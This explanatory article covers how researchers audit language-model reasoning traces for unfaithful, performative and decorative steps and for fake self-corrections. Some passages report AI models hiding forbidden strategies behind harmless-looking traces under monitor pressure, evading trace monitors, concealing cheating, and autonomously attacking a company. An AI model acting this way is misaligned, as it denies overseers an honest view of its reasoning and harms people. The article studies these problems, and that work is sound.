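# Auditing language-model reasoning traces for unfaithful and performative reasoning

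## What a reasoning trace is and who reads it

A reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its answer. It can run from a few lines to many pages, and it tends to read like a person thinking aloud who restates the problem, tries something, doubts it and checks it. Researchers disagree about whether this text should be called reasoning. Auditing a trace means reading or testing it to find out how the model reached its answer and how far a reader can rely on the written account.

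Reasoning traces began as a prompting trick. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts that in 2022 researchers found language models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt contained worked examples, or just an instruction to "think step by step". OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first reasoning model, which is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before answering. Reasoning models are now the standard product. OpenAI's developer documentation recommends one, GPT-6.2 Astra, for most reasoning work, and that model rejects requests to switch the reasoning off. Several of the newest Claude models also reject such requests, according to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to the feature.

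### Why writing things down helps

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. To pick the next token, it passes the question and whatever it has written so far through a stack of layers, each of which performs mathematical operations on the output of the layer below. The top of the stack yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model writes its reasoning trace the same way. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, describes the trace as a scratch pad whose contents go back through all the layers to create the next step.

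A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform one after another before it has to produce a token. A small multiplication fits within that limit, but a calculation in which step 40 needs the result of step 39 may not. Writing out intermediate steps gets around the limit because each written result becomes input to the next pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) makes this precise for transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Without intermediate steps, the depth of the network bounds the number of serial computations, and with T intermediate steps the model can perform T of them. In the paper's experiments on tasks that theorists believe to be inherently serial, models without written steps failed unless they had a very large number of layers.

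How much the text helps depends on its length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), which treats each intermediate token as "a kind of recurrent state", shows that a trace adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the trace grows in proportion to the input, the model can recognise every regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can check, such as whether a string contains an even number of ones.

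These theorems show what written steps make possible, but they do not imply that any particular sentence in a trace contributes to the model's answer. They do support a weaker claim, that a transformer has to write out its reasoning on sufficiently difficult tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) makes this claim central to its case for reading traces. A transformer does not need to write out its reasoning on easy tasks, and which tasks are easy changes as models improve.

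### Rewarding only the answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the fullest public account of how a model learns to write long traces. DeepSeek started with a base model, one that had learned only to predict text, and gave it a template asking for a reasoning process inside one pair of tags and an answer inside another. The model wrote 16 attempts at each training question. The only score came from a simple program, which checked whether the final answer was correct and the tags were in place but did not assess the reasoning between them.

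The training algorithm compares each attempt with the others in its group. An attempt with reward r gets an "advantage" of (r − mean) / standard deviation, using the group's mean and standard deviation, and the update makes attempts with positive advantage more likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, then, ignoring the format score, each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so a pointless recheck in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the multiplication that solved the problem. This largely explains why traces contain material an auditor would want to question.

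The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and its responses grew steadily to hundreds or thousands of tokens. One trace from the middle of training contains the line "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek reported a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait" during training and presented it as a sign that the model had taught itself to reconsider.

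That reading has not held up well. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek's base model on 500 mathematics questions and found "wait" and "verify the problem" in its responses before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote such phrases more often, but more of them did not necessarily mean higher accuracy. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced "wait" through the training histories of open models. Across 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from base models without the habit, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. Yet "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of those runs, and phrases like "let me check" did not replace it.

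Models mostly pick up the word "wait" from training data. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers released every training stage, Kou and colleagues counted 0.04 uses of "wait" per thousand tokens after initial pretraining and 4.03 after the next stage, whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning on the finished base model then raised the rate from about 5 to nearly 13. Rewarding the answer can therefore greatly increase how often a model writes "wait", but it rarely starts the habit. A high count reflects what a model has read as much as how it solves problems.

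Developers also differ in how strictly they avoid training the trace directly. When DeepSeek trained the released R1 (not the experimental R1-Zero), it added a reward for keeping the trace in one language and scored the reasoning as well as the answer for safety. OpenAI tries to avoid such training. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains in *An Alien Mind* that if training rewards outcomes and never supervises the reasoning, it does not directly reward the model for hiding anything in the trace. Pachocki concedes that the boundary between reasoning and other output is blurring, since models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and many of those messages need supervision.

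### An example, and what lies beneath it

Take an invented problem. A school buys 7 boxes of pens with 12 pens in each, and gives away 15 pens. How many are left? A reasoning model might write this trace:

1. There are 7 boxes with 12 pens each, so I need 12 × 7.
2. 12 × 7 = 84.
3. The school gives away 15, so 84 − 15 = 69.
4. Wait, let me check the multiplication.
5. 10 × 7 = 70 and 2 × 7 = 14, and 70 + 14 = 84.
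6. That matches, so the answer is 69.

After the trace ends, the model writes its final answer, "69 pens are left." The number 69 first appears in line 3 of the trace and does not change in lines 4 to 6.

Suppose the user then asks how the model worked it out, and the model replies that it multiplied 12 by 7 and subtracted 15. This explanation is a third kind of text, which the model writes after it has answered. The model may not have the trace to consult. For models released before GPT-5.6, OpenAI's default was to leave reasoning from earlier turns out of the model's input, so such a model would have to reconstruct its method from the question and the answer. GPT-5.6 models receive the earlier reasoning by default, where it is available. The explanation can be accurate, but it could not have contributed to the answer, whereas a trace could have.

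The model's activations underlie all three texts. They are the intermediate results of its computation, long lists of numbers that every layer outputs for each token of the question and the trace. Activations are a far more complete record than the trace, but people can't read them directly. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can record them and train a probe, a small classifier that extracts information from them. For instance, they might train a probe to predict from the activations at the end of line 1 that the answer will be 69.

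Some recent designs do more of the work at this level. Kahn reports that part of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, uses "recurrent depth", in which a block of layers runs several times on its own output before the model writes anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) calls this kind of computation latent thought, and cites a result by Saunshi and colleagues that looped models can perform any deterministic computation a written chain can, in the same number of iterations. In response to the reports about Astra, OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Even so, Semafor quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's impression that Astra can solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", and Pachocki writes that models in general are becoming much smarter without verbalised reasoning.

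### Who can read the raw text

Anyone can read the reasoning trace of an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the model's parameters and whoever runs it sees every token. DeepSeek released R1 this way, as did OpenAI with its gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies hosting these models to return the raw trace unless a request excludes it. The same guide says that OpenAI's own hosted models will not provide the raw trace.

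Closed models work differently, and by late 2026 the three largest American developers had settled on much the same arrangement:

- OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning. Developers can opt in to a summary, and the reasoning itself may come back only in encrypted form, for passing to later calls.
- Anthropic returns at most a summary, which a different model writes. On its newest models the default is to return no thinking text at all, and some of them may refuse a request to recite their reasoning in the answer.
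- Google offers developers what Google's *Gemini thinking* calls thought summaries. In one of its interfaces, each step of thought carries an encrypted signature and, optionally, a summary.

One reason for the secrecy is to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* argues that a model trained this way can acquire the original's capabilities without its safeguards. Pachocki names preventing distillation as a secondary motive at OpenAI, where the main one was to protect the trace from pressure to supervise it.

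Readers can easily mistake a summary of a reasoning trace for the trace itself. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought, but it had released a rewritten summary that two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model. The difference matters a lot to an auditor because even a fair summary can omit parts of the trace. For example, a perfectly fair summary of the pens trace would be "multiply 12 by 7, then subtract 15", which leaves out lines 4 to 6. OpenAI's outside customers can still see the exact number of reasoning tokens in a trace, but not its content.

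Developers read raw traces, increasingly with software. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring everything Astra-class models do inside the company, including their traces. A few outside evaluators also get access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, raw traces from their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR (2026) also had raw traces for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that June, under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published text. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on-site work by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

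Everyone else who wants raw text has to study open-weight models. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine acknowledged that negative findings from these models, especially small ones, may not always apply to the latest commercial systems.

### Why audit a trace

The simplest reason to read a trace is to find mistakes. If line 2 of the pens trace had been 12 × 7 = 74, the answer would have been 59, and a reader could see at once where it went wrong. A reader can also find a correct answer that rests on bad steps, such as two errors that cancel. That matters most where nobody has an answer key. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that "you want the right answer for the right reason" because that makes it possible to trust these systems.

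A second reason is cost. OpenAI says a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and both OpenAI and Anthropic charge for those tokens even when the customer never sees them. Half the lines in the pens trace are a recheck that changes nothing. A developer could save money by cutting such rechecks if they almost never change an answer, but they may well be worth paying for if they catch an error one time in twenty. The developer can't tell which is the case from a single trace.

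The third reason is to judge whether the text can serve as evidence about the model. In July 2026 several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' traces was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring traces for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Both uses depend on traces being largely faithful and not performative. A faithful trace correctly reports what produced the answer, while a performative trace reads as deliberation when the model has already settled on its answer.

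There is some reason to doubt this assumption. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its own trace and less likely to put incriminating information there, though much of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. METR had found cheating and concealment when it evaluated Sol, but was somewhat reassured by how visible they were, partly because OpenAI had not trained against the trace. METR added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to evade detection.

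## What makes reasoning text unfaithful, performative or decorative

People who say a reasoning trace can't be trusted may mean different things. The arithmetic may be wrong, or the model may have left out something that influenced it. The model may have settled on its answer before it began to write, or many of the lines may have had no effect on the answer. A trace can have any of these faults without the others, and each needs its own test. The table applies the terms to the invented pens problem from the previous section, where the model works out 12 × 7 = 84 and 84 − 15 = 69 in lines 1 to 3 and rechecks the multiplication in lines 4 to 6.

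| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect reasoning | A step is false or does not follow | Line 2 is 12 × 7 = 74, and the model goes on to answer 59 |
| Omission | Something influenced the answer, and the trace leaves it out | The question includes the remark "my teacher got 71". The model answers 71 because of it, and the trace never mentions the teacher |
| Justification after the fact | The model writes its reasons when its answer is already fixed | The model would have answered 69 before line 1, and lines 1 to 3 only support that answer |
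| Performative reasoning | The text reads as deliberation although the model has already settled on its answer | The model has settled on 69 by the end of line 1, yet line 4 is "Wait, let me check the multiplication" |
| Decorative step | The step has almost no causal effect on the answer | The model ignores line 5, and would ignore it even if line 2 were wrong |
| Redundancy | Something else would have supplied the same result | Line 5 arrives at 84 a second time, and the model could use either line 2 or line 5 |

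A reader can check arithmetic from the text alone and can often spot repetition. The other entries are claims about how the model produced its answer, which a reader cannot confirm or rule out from the text.

### Where "faithful" comes from

The usual definition of faithfulness predates reasoning models. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg called an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", and *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adopted that definition. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that traces can fail to meet it. They reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter on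 the next question too, and their traces argued for it on other grounds without mentioning the pattern.

Barez and colleagues split faithfulness into four criteria. The written steps should be causally relevant, so that changing them can change the answer. The answer should depend on the stated reasoning and not on a hidden factor. The trace should be complete, disclosing every critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound by ordinary standards such as logic.

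They say soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason incorrectly, but then call all four criteria, including soundness, jointly necessary. The first position is better. If the model actually computes 12 × 7 = 74 and subtracts 15 from that, a trace containing the mistake is an accurate record that a developer can use to find the fault. Requiring soundness would make every such record count as unfaithful.

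Completeness also needs a limit, because no readable trace could list every operation in the network. Barez and colleagues ask only for the causally important factors. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, go further and treat omission as a separate fault from unfaithfulness. They argue that a trace has to leave something out because it compresses computation spread across the whole network into linear prose. That is fair for minor influences, but less convincing when the missing factor changed the answer, because someone who reads only the arithmetic will then be wrong about why the model answered 71.

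### Wrong steps, right answers

A trace with mistakes in it can still end in the right answer, and the quickest way to see what happened is to follow the written steps. Suppose the model misreads the pens problem as 6 boxes of 14, still gets 84, subtracts 15 and answers 69. The trace gets both the number of boxes and the number of pens per box wrong, but its steps do lead to 69, so it may well be faithful.

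If line 2 is 12 × 7 = 74 and line 3 is 84 − 15 = 69, the model must have obtained the 84 from somewhere other than line 2. Barez and colleagues call this silent error correction. In their example, a model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, to calculate the perimeter without flagging the change.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case, the illogical leap, in which models used clearly invalid steps to reach correct answers to hard mathematics problems. When asked about such a step in a separate conversation, the same model classified it as illogical. The written argument could not have justified the answer, but this does not show how the model reached it.

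A correct answer may not depend on a correct trace. According to Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati's lab at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model's performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse.

### Reasons written after the answer is fixed

A trace does not necessarily cause the answer that follows it. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc if the model produces it after the conclusion is guaranteed.

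Arcuschin and colleagues give a similar example. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the printed trace it reasoned from the hemispheres the two places are in. They then reversed the question, so that the correct answer was yes. The model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, and in the printed trace it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument seems passable on its own, and the inconsistency becomes clear only when a reader compares the two.

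Arcuschin and colleagues favour the interpretation that the model leaned towards "no" and then found reasons for it, partly because their probes could detect some of the bias before the reasoning began. They concede that they have not established whether the leaning produced the reasons or the reasons produced the answer. Changing the order of the names might change which facts the model recalls, and those facts might then decide the answer.

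Lanham and colleagues say explicitly that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc. For example, a model might multiply and subtract internally before it writes anything, and then faithfully write down the same steps. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) documents the reverse, where traces influenced the answer but were unfaithful. In some small models trained on a larger model's traces, the trace often steered the model towards an answer that a cue in the prompt had suggested, but never acknowledged the cue.

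### Performative reasoning

The label comes from *Performative Thinking?* (2025), by Palod, Stechly and colleagues, who asked whether a longer trace means a model is working on a harder problem. They trained a transformer of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each on a 30 × 30 grid. Each maze came with a log from A*, a standard search algorithm, so the model learned to write "reasoning" that listed the grid cells A* had considered. This set-up is useful because difficulty can be measured exactly, by counting the operations A* needs.

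The model found a valid path in 80% of new mazes of the type it had trained on, and the length of its trace roughly followed the true difficulty on mazes of that type. This relation disappeared on mazes built by a quite different method. The researchers also tried 100 grids with no walls, which are about the easiest version of the task. The model solved 5 of them, and on some it kept writing until it hit its limit of 32,000 tokens.

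This is good evidence against treating length as a measure of effort, at least in a small network that has learned to imitate search logs. It is not evidence that the reasoning was "performative", which researchers now tend to use to mean that the model already had the answer. In 95 of the 100 empty grids, the model never produced a valid path.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave the term this later meaning in *Reasoning Theater*. They call reasoning performative when a model keeps writing apparent step-by-step reasoning without disclosing that it is already confident of its answer. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-R1 was given a multiple-choice question about the term "New World Order". Before R1 wrote anything, a probe on its activations predicted its final answer with over 90% confidence. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times,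 while the probe's prediction did not change.

Whether a trace is performative depends on when the model reached its answer and whether the trace discloses this. A trace that opened with "The answer is 69, because ..." would be a justification after the fact, but it would not be performative, because it doesn't present the model as undecided. A performative trace can be accurate about the reasons for an answer and misleading only about when the model reached it.

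A model has settled on an answer only if that answer stays the same to the end of the trace, and high confidence at one step does not guarantee that. In another of Boppana and colleagues' examples, about Python syntax, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that is right for Python 2. At step 38 the trace turned to Python 3, and the text and the probe both switched to a different answer. An auditor who had seen only the first 37 steps might well have dismissed whatever came next as performative.

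### Decorative steps and alternative steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, call a step decorative if it looks like reasoning but has minimal causal influence on the answer. Their main contribution to the definition is to show where the natural test (corrupting the step and seeing whether the answer changes) goes wrong.

A model might be asked for the distance d between the centres of the circumscribed and inscribed circles of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15. In one trace, the model calculates the radii of the two circles, R = 65/8 and r = 4, then uses Euler's formula, d² = R(R − 2r), to get d = √65/8. The model needs both steps, so corrupting either one makes the answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues call these "and" steps.

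A different trace gets the distance from Euler's formula in one step and then confirms it by calculating the coordinates of both centres. Either step is enough to give the answer, which makes them "or" steps. If one is corrupted, the model can still take the answer from the other, so a test that corrupts one step at a time shows no effect and wrongly classes both as decorative when they are only redundant. To detect such steps, Zhao and colleagues' True-Thinking Score also tests each step with the earlier steps corrupted.

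This problem commonly arises when a model correctly checks an answer that is already correct. The recheck in the pens trace rightly leaves the answer unchanged. Whether the check works depends on what the model would have done if line 2 had been 74. The check works if the model would have relied on line 5 and answered 69, but it is decorative if the model would have answered 59 despite the correct multiplication in line 5. The original trace looks the same in either case. Even a successful test would show only that line 5 can supply the answer when line 2 is wrong, not that the model used line 5 when line 2 was right.

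The alternative route to the answer may not appear in the text. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was explaining why √144 is 12. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", it still answered 12. It might have ignored the step, or it might have retrieved the same fact internally. Zhao and colleagues define a step with minimal effect as unfaithful. That seems too quick if the model retrieved the fact internally, because the step then describes something the model did. It is safer to use "decorative" to describe a step's effect and to judge separately whether the step is accurate.

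An explanation can be useful to a reader even if it is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues imagine a medical model that copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation played no part in the diagnosis, so it is decorative as well as unfaithful. A doctor can still use it to check whether the diagnosis makes sense. But the doctor may also take it as evidence of how the model works, and so trust the next diagnosis even though the training data may contain no similar case.

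### Dots that improve answers

Meaningless text in a reasoning trace can also affect a model's answer. Lanham and colleagues looked for this effect in 2023 by replacing a model's trace with rows of dots, and found no gain in accuracy over answering directly. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that dots can help in principle. They trained a small, 34-million-parameter transformer to decide whether any three items in a list of numbers add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. The model failed when it had to answer immediately, but reached 100% accuracy with dots between the question and the answer.

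The dots helped only after special training that included worked examples whose steps the network could carry out in parallel. Examples in which each step depended on the one before did not teach the network to use the dots. This fits the theory in the previous section, because a row of dots gives the network more places to calculate in parallel but contains no written result for the next step to build on.

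Some large models can now benefit from meaningless filler text without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two open-weight models on small systems of equations. Putting filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. To test whether the filler positions carried real information, they transplanted DeepSeek V3's activations at the dots from one problem into a matched problem. The answer changed in about 35% of cases, although it became the other problem's answer in only about 6%. They could also decode intermediate values from the activations at those positions, so someone with access to the network could detect a calculation that readers of the text could not see.

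Filler is a limit case of omission. Pfau and colleagues call it a limit case of unfaithfulness, but a dot makes no claim that could be false. Filler isn't performative either, because nobody would mistake it for deliberation, and it is hardly decorative if accuracy halves without it. This matters to auditors because a sentence may also help the model by taking up space, whatever its content. Deleting the sentence removes both the space and the content, so changing a number in it is a cleaner test of whether the content matters.

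### Faithful to what?

Zhao and colleagues point out that faithfulness is always relative to a target, which for them is the model's answer. Other researchers choose other targets, often without saying so. Suppose the model in the pens example settled on 69 at the end of line 1, by multiplying and subtracting internally, and then ignored its recheck. Its trace would be right about what caused the answer but misleading about when the model reached it, since line 4 suggests that the model is still deciding. The trace would also be wrong about whether half of its lines affected the answer.

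Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, make the point formally. They write P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer, and ask for three properties:

- Sufficiency means that H(A | C) is low, where H measures uncertainty. Someone who has read the trace can predict the answer.
- Completeness means that I(P; A | C) is close to zero, where I measures shared information. Once someone has the trace, the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer.
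- Necessity means that the answer depends causally on the trace, so that altering the trace alters the answer.

These properties are logically independent. The pens trace is sufficient, because it contains the number 69, but it is not necessary if the model would have answered 69 without it. A trace the model relied on can still be incomplete if the teacher's remark also pushed the answer towards 71. Necessity is the hardest to establish, because the auditor can't do it by reading the transcript and has to change the trace and see what happens.

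A reasoning trace can fail one test of faithfulness and pass another. Zaman and Srivastava took traces that had failed a test for mentioning a planted hint and tested whether the trace, or a step in it, affected the answer. For some models, more than half of these traces passed.

Even classifiers with the same target can disagree. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 traces, all from cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. They rated 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of the traces faithful. The results differed mainly because a trace can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason for the answer, and the strictest classifier counted only traces that presented it as a reason. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked first of twelve under one classifier and seventh under another. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little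 unless the researchers say what they counted. There is also no reference measure to settle such disagreements. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes all existing metrics as proxies, because nobody has the ground truth about a model's underlying reasoning.

### From "no effect" to "deceptive"

Words like "performative", "decorative" and "fake" suggest a performer with an audience in mind. It is easy to slide from a finding that a step did nothing to a claim that the model was trying to fool someone. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

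1. Altering the step did not change the answer.
2. So the step had no effect on the answer.
3. So the model did not do the reasoning that the step describes.
4. So the step gives readers a false picture of how the model reached its answer.
5. So the step is deceptive, meaning that it is there in order to give that false picture.

Every inference in this chain can fail. An unchanged answer does not show that the step had no effect, because the step may be an "or" step whose partner was still intact. Even if the step had no effect, the model may have done the same reasoning internally, as it may have with √144. And if the model did no such reasoning, the step misleads only readers who take it as a report of what the model did, since "10 × 7 = 70" is still true as arithmetic.

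The last inference, that a step is deceptive, is the weakest, because a step can mislead readers without having been written to mislead them. Calling it deceptive requires evidence that its effect on readers helps explain why the model wrote it. Most idle steps have a more ordinary explanation that doesn't involve readers. Rewarding only the answer also reinforces pointless rechecks, and phrases like "wait" come largely from training data, as the previous section described.

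Boppana and colleagues reach a similar view using the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that cooperative speakers try to be truthful, relevant, clear and brief. Rewarding correct answers tends to favour text that is relevant and not blatantly false, but it does little to encourage brevity or clarity. The resulting traces are long and don't mention that the model settled on an answer early. Boppana and colleagues write that any communicative "intent" behind these traces is at most a means of earning the reward.

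Careful researchers can also attribute intent without evidence. Arcuschin and colleagues write that the systematic pattern in their yes-or-no questions "suggests deliberate rationalization". Their data support "systematic", but they have no evidence for "deliberate". Zhao and colleagues move from decorative steps to the possibility that models could conceal how they really decide. That possibility is reasonable, since concealment requires a model's text to differ from its computation and their experiments show that it can, but this is far from showing a case of concealment. Quanta Magazine recalls that the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized this habit in 1976, complaining that researchers named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then took the names as evidence of what the programs did.

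Deceptive traces can still occur. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training penalised models for traces that a monitor flagged. The models learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to use the forbidden strategy. In this case, the traces' effect on the reader does explain their content, because training favoured whatever got past the monitor.

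## Fake self-refinement, or revising without changing anything

Fake self-refinement is text that appears to check, correct or improve earlier work but doesn't. A reader who sees "Wait, let me check" in a trace is likely to trust the answer more, but in these cases they have no good reason to. The word "fake" does not imply intent, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### Four forms

The pens problem, where the right answer is 84 − 15 = 69, is enough to show the main forms:

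- A recheck that repeats the first derivation. The model writes "12 × 7 = 84. Let me double-check: 12 × 7 = 84, yes." Whatever caused a slip the first time is likely to cause it again.
- An announced correction that leaves the error in place. The model has written 12 × 7 = 74 and answered 59. It adds "I made a mistake in the multiplication, let me redo it", lays the calculation out differently, and arrives at 59 again.
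- An invented error that the model then "fixes". The trace had 84 all along, but the model writes "I put 74 earlier, which is wrong. It should be 84."
- A critique followed by an unchanged draft. A user asks the model to review its answer of 59. The model writes a sensible paragraph about the need to check multiplication, and submits 59.

The running example from the earlier sections is not a clear case of any of these. Line 5 splits 12 into 10 and 2, which is a different route to 84 and could have exposed a mistake in line 2. But the model never rechecks the subtraction in line 3, so "That matches" applies only to line 2.

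An auditor can catch a repeated derivation or an invented error by comparing lines of the trace. An unchanged draft is harder to judge because a correct draft should be left alone, so the auditor needs to know the right answer.

### Sorting rechecks by what happens to the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, look only at the answers before and after a recheck, so they don't have to interpret the recheck itself. They split each trace at its line breaks and give the question and the numbered lines to another language model, gpt-oss-120b. This extractor lists every line that states a candidate answer, or a value one trivial step away from it. For example, if the question asks for the last three digits of a number, a line that gives the whole number counts. The extractor does not solve the problem or judge the answers. A rule-based program then marks each candidate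 right or wrong, and the text between two consecutive candidates counts as one reflection.

This gives five classes of reflection, here with answers from the pens problem:

| Change | First candidate | Next candidate | Kang and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 69 | 69 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong to the same wrong answer | 59 | 59 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong to right | 59 | 69 | Corrective |
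| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 59 | 67 | Neither |
| Right to wrong | 69 | 59 | Neither |

The running example has two candidate answers, "84 − 15 = 69" in line 3 and "the answer is 69" in line 6. Both are correct, so its only reflection is right to right, which makes it confirmatory.

Kang and colleagues applied the scheme to eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, collecting 3,427 traces from each on five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and corrective ones usually made up less than 2%. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Six of the eight models produced more candidates on MATH-500, the easiest set, than on the much harder AIME 2024. Magistral Small averaged 9.3 candidates per trace on MATH-500 and 3.9 on AIME 2024.

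The corrective share is below 2% of all reflections, but most reflections follow an answer that was already right, so this figure doesn't show how often rechecking fixes a wrong one. The paper's accuracy tables allow a rough estimate of that. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's first candidate was right 92.2% of the time and its final answer 97.4%, so the reflections removed a net two thirds of its errors. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 82.1%, a net repair of about one error in fifty. DeepSeek-R1-0528 shows nearly the same pattern. Rechecking seems to fix slips on problems well within the model's ability and to do very little for hard ones.

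Even the good result on easy problems may be partly an artefact. Four people examined 426 extracted candidates and judged about 94% correct. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate value for an answer, a correct answer that follows will look like a wrong-to-right correction. About 6% of extractions were faulty and corrective reflections were mostly under 2%, so such mistakes could account for many of the apparent corrections. The human check also covered only lines the extractor had picked out, so it doesn't measure how many candidates the extractor missed.

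Kang and colleagues' method also misses corrections that a model makes before its first answer. If a model writes 12 × 7 = 74 and changes it to 84 before reaching any answer, the method counts the correction as part of the first attempt. Their finding is about revisions made after an answer, and it doesn't show how often models correct a step along the way.

"Confirmatory" also covers different kinds of text. Between two statements of the same answer, such as 69, a trace can contain a useful independent check, a bare repetition, or an invented error with its "fix". Fake self-refinement does the most harm when a wrong answer stays the same, because the trace then presents a mistake as confirmed.

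### Corrections that keep the error

In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) look more closely at such endorsed mistakes. The title is short for "Forest of Errors", after their observation that one mistake in a trace branches into others. They compared the first complete solution in a trace with any later ones, for five models on AIME 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Of the cases where at least one was wrong, both the first and later solutions were wrong in 75.4% to 82.8%. The later solutions turned a right answer into a wrong one in 13.0% to 21.2% of these cases, and corrected a wrong one in 0.9% to 7.1%.

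The paper presents the first of these figures as the chance that a wrong first solution stays wrong, but this understates the problem because the denominator includes cases where the first solution was right. Without those cases, between 92% and 99% of wrong first solutions stayed wrong. The right-to-wrong figures look worse than they are because the total leaves out the many cases where both solutions were right. In another of the paper's experiments, cutting off later solutions once the answer had stabilised changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points on any benchmark.

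Jiang and colleagues also measured announced corrections directly, by inserting text signalling an error into Qwen3-8B traces that contained early mistakes. They sorted the model's responses into three kinds. In a true correction, the model identifies the error and fixes it. In a refusal, it denies the error or silently keeps it. In a fake correction, it edits the wording but continues with the same faulty logic.

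| Response to the warning | During the first solution | During later solutions |
|---|---|---|
| True correction | 67.1% | about 5% |
| Fake correction | 32.4% | 64.2% |
| Refusal | 0.5% | 31.1% |

About a third of the responses were fake corrections in the first solution, where the model did best, and nearly all were by the final solution. This is the clearest evidence that a model can acknowledge a mistake, appear to correct it, and continue reasoning from it.

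This result comes from only one model, with 8 billion parameters. The researchers supplied the warning, so the percentages measure how the model responds when told about an error, not how often it makes empty announcements unprompted. By the later solutions, an early mistake has also had more time to spread, leaving more to undo.

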